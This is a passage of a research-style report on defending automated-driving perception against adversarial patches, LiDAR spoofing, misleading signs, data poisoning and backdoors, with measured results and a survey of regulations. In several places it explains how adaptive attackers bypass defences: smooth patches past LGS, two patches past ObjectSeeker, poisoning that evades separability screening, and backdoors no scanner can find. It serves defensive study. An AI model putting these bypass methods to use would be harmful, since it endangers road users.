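The attack has to run again for every batch of images because the weights keep changing. If it takes ten steps, each using about as much compute as an ordinary training step, training costs about 11 times as much. A training run for the large end-to-end model in the earlier estimate would then cost about 24 million euros instead of 2.2 million. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a cheaper method that reuses gradients, but still calls the cost an open problem. For object detectors, *IPG* (2025) considers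 it impractical to make a new patch at every step, because a patch can go in so many places. Developers who reuse a fixed set of patches risk training a model that resists only those patches.

*VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much accuracy image classifiers lose through adversarial training. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models classified 50% to 84% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 94% for the reference model. Under a standard set of strong attacks that changed each pixel value only slightly, the adversarially trained models classified 26% to 64% correctly. Some of the gap with the reference model comes from older or smaller designs, but a substantial loss remained in comparisons of models with the same architecture.

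The training method affects how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when a developer trains it to resist attacks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested models that identify where a photograph was taken. Its method lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.6 and 4.7 percentage points on two models, which reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training achieved higher accuracy under attack only when it lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 14 points.

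*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss for an object detector intended for driving. Training a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches lowered its average precision on ordinary images from 56.2% to 53.9%. The table shows how often patches still succeeded, including by causing a wrong class or a badly placed box.

| Attack | Undefended detector | Trained on stop sign patches |
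|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car, freely placed patch | 86.8% | 50.4% |

The training worked well on stop signs and helped somewhat with traffic lights and cars, but it did not help with people. A developer would therefore have to train on every kind of object an attacker might choose. The attacker in this comparison designed the patches against the undefended detector, so the figures do not show how well the trained detector would resist a patch designed against it.

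### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences look for the patch in the image and cover it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on pictures of people, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised average precision from 30.7% to 76.5% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD was almost as accurate but took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car. The fastest, SAC, took 44 milliseconds, still more than the 28 available at 36 images a second, though dedicated hardware could close that smaller gap.

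The defences performed much worse when the attacker knew how they worked. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, and that SAC was especially easy to bypass. PAD was more resistant because its complex model makes it hard for the attacker to calculate useful gradients.

LGS, another of the nine, smooths the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so an attacker can get past it with a smooth patch. When Wu and colleagues tried this on stop signs, the patch succeeded in 37.5% of images without a defence and 41.4% with LGS. SAC, which looks mainly for square, noisy patches, made no difference to any of their four stop sign attacks.

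### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can defeat it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents one for object detectors. The defence runs the detector on several partly covered copies of an image. If the covering in one copy hides the whole of an attacker's patch, the detector can find the object in that copy as if there were no patch.

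1. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, it covers one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other side, then does the reverse. This gives 120 partly covered images.
3. It also runs the detector on the complete image.
4. It discards a box from a covered image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the complete image. Such a box is probably a duplicate.
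5. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and adds them to the boxes from the complete image.

Suppose a patch beside a pedestrian makes the detector miss the pedestrian in the complete image. Splitting the image at a vertical line between the two gives a copy that covers the patch but leaves the pedestrian visible. The detector finds the pedestrian in that copy, and step 4 does not discard the box.

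An attacker might try to create a false box that causes step 4 to discard the correct one. The proof allows for this. If *b* is a box found with the patch covered and *g* is the object's true box, the final output is certain to overlap the object by more than

(0.6 × area of *b* − area of *b* outside *g*) / area of *g*

If a pedestrian's true box covers 20,000 pixels, a 12,000-pixel box entirely inside it guarantees an overlap of more than 36%. If 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels lie outside, the result is negative, so there is no guarantee. To certify an object, the researchers check that at least one suitable box exists for every possible patch position.

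In the main results, a detection counts if its class is correct and its box overlaps the object at all. The guarantee therefore means that the system will report a pedestrian with a box that overlaps the real one, though the box may be inaccurate. The guarantee holds for a single image and a single patch, whatever the patch shows. The table gives the share of objects certified on KITTI, a public set of driving images, for a square patch covering 1% of the image. The underlying detector was set to find 80% of the objects in ordinary images.

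| Position of the patch | Objects with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Far from the object (more than 10% of the image away) | 82.3% |
| Closer, but not touching it | 48.9% |
| Anywhere, including on the object | 10.3% |

The first figure can exceed 80% because ordinary tests require a much more accurate bounding box. ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on clean images only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.9%.

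The last row matters most for signs, because attackers stick patches on them, but it is somewhat pessimistic. The assumed patch takes up one percent of a KITTI image, or about 68 by 68 pixels. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide appears that size to KITTI's camera from about 8 metres. Any farther away, the assumed patch could cover the whole sign, and no detector could find the sign. A real sticker covers only part of a sign and takes up fewer pixels as the car gets farther away.

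Tests with actual patches still suggest that the protection is weak when the patch is on the object. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker lowered the success rate of RP2 on stop signs only from 70.1% to 60.2%, and did not lower the success rate of one attack on cars.

They also found that ObjectSeeker takes 96.6 times as long to run as the undefended detector. One ordinary pass takes about 15 milliseconds on the small Nvidia computer they used, so ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per image. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in that time, more than the 16 metres it needs to stop under full braking. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds by using eight workstation graphics cards, smaller images and ten lines in each direction. That is still more than 28 milliseconds, and no car would carry eight graphics cards for this purpose alone. Xiang and colleagues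 suggest applying the defence to only some images.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows how it works, but it assumes a single patch, so an attacker can get around it by using two. Defending against two patches requires combinations of masks, which raises the number of detector runs from 120 to well over a thousand. In a small test on everyday photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 5.1% of objects against two half-size patches when the patches could be on the object.

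Some certified methods guarantee only an alarm, which warns the car that something is wrong with a sign but doesn't identify what the sign says. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method succeeded more than 80% of the time against actual patch attacks on image classifiers, in tests that included German traffic signs.

### Checks over time

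A real stop sign doesn't vanish when a car is 12 metres away, and Wu and colleagues use this in one version of their defence, AdROD-II. If a tracked object disappears without first shrinking or moving out of view, and stays missing for three images, the system treats this as an attack and starts a search that takes more computation.

The search uses a generator that produces up to ten slightly different versions of the detector from random numbers. Each version processes the image with its pixels shuffled in a different order, which it was trained to handle. A patch designed to deceive one version is unlikely to deceive them all. The search stops as soon as one version detects the missing object.

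In an outdoor test with a printed patch, the undefended detector missed the stop sign in 78% of images between 12 and 8 metres, and in all images between 8 and 4 metres. With the AdROD-II defence, it missed the sign in an average of 5.8% of images over the whole approach. The defence was less effective on recordings from a different camera on a car driving at 20 km/h, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 75.9% to 34.5%.

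In a simulation, the car missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h and rarely missed one at 40 km/h. The system processed 68.7 images a second when it detected nothing suspicious and 13.9 during an attack. Another version, AdROD-I, which runs all ten detectors on every image, processed 5.4 images a second.

The researchers tested adaptive attacks only on AdROD-I. An attacker who had the generator, but not the random numbers, raised the success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. This is little evidence about how well the check over time, AdROD-II, would resist such attacks. AdROD-II searches only for objects it has already detected, so an attacker who knows this would try to hide the sign from the beginning. The attacks on production cars described earlier suggest that this is difficult, and spatial memorisation exploits the same difficulty with less computation.

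*That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes a way to detect misclassified objects rather than missing ones. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a person, the "person" will still move and change size like a car. Their system, PercepGuard, checks whether each object's track fits its class. It detected 99% of adaptive attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to each object, a street with 20 road users would produce one false alarm on average, so a car couldn't brake for every alarm.

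### LiDAR pulses and impossible shadows

Random pulse timing makes it hard for an attacker to place false points. Suppose a scanner delays each pulse by a random time of up to 1,000 nanoseconds, and the attacker must hit a 20-nanosecond window to put a point within 1.5 metres of its intended position. Only 2% of the false pulses succeed, so an attacker who sends 2,000 of them to create a phantom car puts about 40 points on it and scatters the rest over 150 metres.

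An attacker who knows about the random timing can hide objects instead, because scattered points are enough for that. Sato and colleagues did this with their flooding attack, and an adapted version also worked against pulse fingerprinting at longer range. Kim and Kaur say that LiDAR defences often fall short.

Software can also check whether a scene is physically possible. A real car blocks the laser, so the scanner records no points behind it. If a "car" has many points behind it, the laser must have passed through it. CARLO, a defence in the 2020 study that introduced the black-box LiDAR attack, uses this check and lowered the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%.

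Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists in *Shadow-Catcher*. Their system computes where an object's shadow should fall and examines the points inside it. It identified false shadows with more than 94% accuracy on KITTI and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. They also report that the system withstood attacks that add points behind a real pedestrian to make it dismiss the pedestrian as a phantom.

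Both defences were developed before attackers could inject enough points to imitate a whole car. When a false return replaces a real one, the real point behind the phantom disappears, so a dense phantom should produce a fairly convincing shadow. Neither appears to have been tested against such an attack in published work.

The frustum attack on sensor fusion is another adaptive case. Hallyburton and colleagues report that existing defences against LiDAR spoofing did not detect it.

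### Comparing sensors

A fusion model can learn to detect when data from one sensor is inconsistent with data from the others. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network to identify the inconsistent source, if there is one, so that the fusion model relies more on the consistent ones. On object detection, this improved robustness by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier fusion methods, without reducing performance on unaltered data.

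The attacker in these tests could change only one source, but could use the model itself to design the change. The tests therefore don't cover attacks that cause the same error in two sensors, such as shaped objects that deceive both camera and LiDAR.

Comparison is also limited when only one sensor can detect the relevant detail. LiDAR can confirm that a flat panel stands at the roadside, but it usually can't distinguish a 30 from an 80 on it. If the sign is temporary and not on the map, the car may have nothing to check the camera's reading against.

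### Signs read as instructions

No published study appears to have tested a defence against CHAI's signs on a model that drives a car. The closest evidence concerns typographic attacks, in which a written word causes an image model to misidentify what a picture shows. CLIP is a widely used model that links images and text. *Dyslexify*, a 2025 study, located the parts of CLIP that pass on what is written in a picture and switched them off. This raised accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 19.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

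A car can't use this defence as it stands because it has to read signs. A developer could use one model that reads text and another that doesn't, and let only the second decide whether the road ahead is free. The word "Proceed" on a sign then couldn't make the car overlook a pedestrian. This idea also needs testing, since an ordinary adversarial patch could still deceive the second model.

### Keeping track of training data

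A record of origin lists which car made a recording and when, who labelled it, and which models were trained on it. The car can digitally sign each recording, and the developer can store a checksum for it. Comparing the file with its checksum before training reveals any change made since the checksum was stored.

Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses for images, and whoever buys an expired domain can replace the images there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of two such datasets for 60 dollars. Stored checksums would have exposed the new images, but they would also have rejected harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures, so developers would have lost some good data.

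Checksums and signatures don't detect a scene that someone staged in front of the camera, or a wrong label from an authorised employee, because in both cases the record is genuine. Once the problem is discovered, the developer can still use the record to find everything the same person labelled and every model trained on that data.

### Screening the examples

Poisoned examples often leave traces inside a trained model. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry train a model on the suspect data, take the numerical features it computes for every image in a class, such as stop signs, and find the direction in which these features vary most. If some of the images carry a trigger, it often causes much of this variation, so the poisoned images lie at one extreme. The developer removes the most extreme images and retrains the model.

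In tests on small everyday images, this method often removed every poisoned example. Afterwards, the trigger caused errors at a rate within one percentage point of the rate in a model trained on clean data. But the method discards a fixed share of every class, including classes with no poisoned images, and some of the discarded images may be the rare ones a driving company paid most to collect.

Defences that separate poisoned examples from clean ones also fail if the poisoned examples don't stand out. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi and colleagues designed adaptive poisoning that mixes the two groups. They added some images that had the trigger and the correct label, so the model couldn't rely on the trigger alone, and they weakened the trigger during training. Several of these defences failed against the attack.

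### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A developer who receives a pretrained model may not have its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for the trigger in the model itself. For each class *t*, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, by minimising

*L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ), *t*) + λ × size of *m*

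where *m* marks the pixels to replace, Δ is the new content and λ controls how much size matters. In an honest model, turning arbitrary signs into "speed limit" takes a large pattern. If there is a backdoor, a pattern the size of the trigger is enough.

Suppose the smallest patterns for five classes cover 100, 110, 90, 105 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The method divides each class's distance from the median by 1.48 times 10, or 14.8. The last class scores 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4, and the method treats scores above 2 as suspicious. In the original tests, which included German traffic signs, every model with a backdoor scored above 3 and every clean model scored below 2.

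This separation depends on a small trigger that works on all classes. A large trigger, or one that looks like mud spread over a road, may not produce an unusually small pattern. The lane detection backdoor by Han and colleagues has no target class, so there is nothing to compare. With VillainNet, the defender must also choose which subnetwork to scan.

Object detectors are harder to scan for backdoors because one image contains many boxes and a trigger may affect only some of them. *Django* (2023), a method by Shen and colleagues, gives more weight to the boxes that react most strongly. On 168 detectors, it was up to 38% more accurate at finding backdoors than six other methods.

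No scanner can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs will find. A developer can give such an attacker fewer opportunities by training the final model on its own computers, with data whose origin it has checked, but it then loses the savings from using outside models.

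### What standards require of carmakers

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity rules for vehicle approval in countries that apply it, including European Union members. Manufacturers must have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether their measures work. They must also monitor attacks after vehicles are sold and report on them at least once a year.

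An annex to the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider, including false messages to the vehicle and tampering with sensor measurements, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not explicitly require tests with adversarial patches, false LiDAR points or misleading signs. A manufacturer has to run such tests only if it judges them relevant in its own risk assessment or the approval authority considers them relevant.

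ISO/SAE 21434, a standard from 2021, describes the engineering work behind a vehicle cybersecurity management system. For each part of the vehicle, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, estimate how feasible each attack is, set security goals and verify that the design meets them. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies or set a test for deceptive inputs to a learned model. Many manufacturers use it as evidence that they comply with UN Regulation 155.

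ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to define safety requirements for the AI component, manage the quality of its data, show evidence that it meets the requirements and keep monitoring it in use. They may also have to demonstrate robustness. But the document is mainly about a model's own errors, and it contains no mandatory adversarial patch test or pass mark.

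### Rules for automated driving in four jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Tests against deceptive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping; a broader regulation in preparation | Not explicitly required |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles, plus UN Regulation 155 | Not explicitly required |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; crash reporting; state permits | Voluntary federal guidance only |
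| China | GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity; separate rules for automated driving | Not explicitly required |

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft global regulation for automated driving systems, and the forum responsible for vehicle rules was due to vote on it in June. The draft would require manufacturers to monitor their systems on the road and to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. An authority could ask how a safety case deals with deceptive signs, but the draft largely lets the manufacturer choose the evidence.

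The EU's AI Act is the most explicit law on the subject. For high-risk systems, it calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so those rules could place similar requirements on carmakers.

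In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2022 cybersecurity guidance comes closest to addressing the attacks described here. The voluntary guidance advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, LiDAR and radar spoofing, blinded cameras and false positives in machine learning. California requires companies that apply for a permit to certify that their cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false control commands. This requirement does not cover stickers on road signs, because they involve neither an intrusion nor a false command.

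China's cybersecurity standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028. It prescribes more specific tests than Regulation 155, including tests of external connections, communications, software updates and stored data. None of them covers how the perception model handles a deceptive image, so a car can pass them all and still misread a sign.
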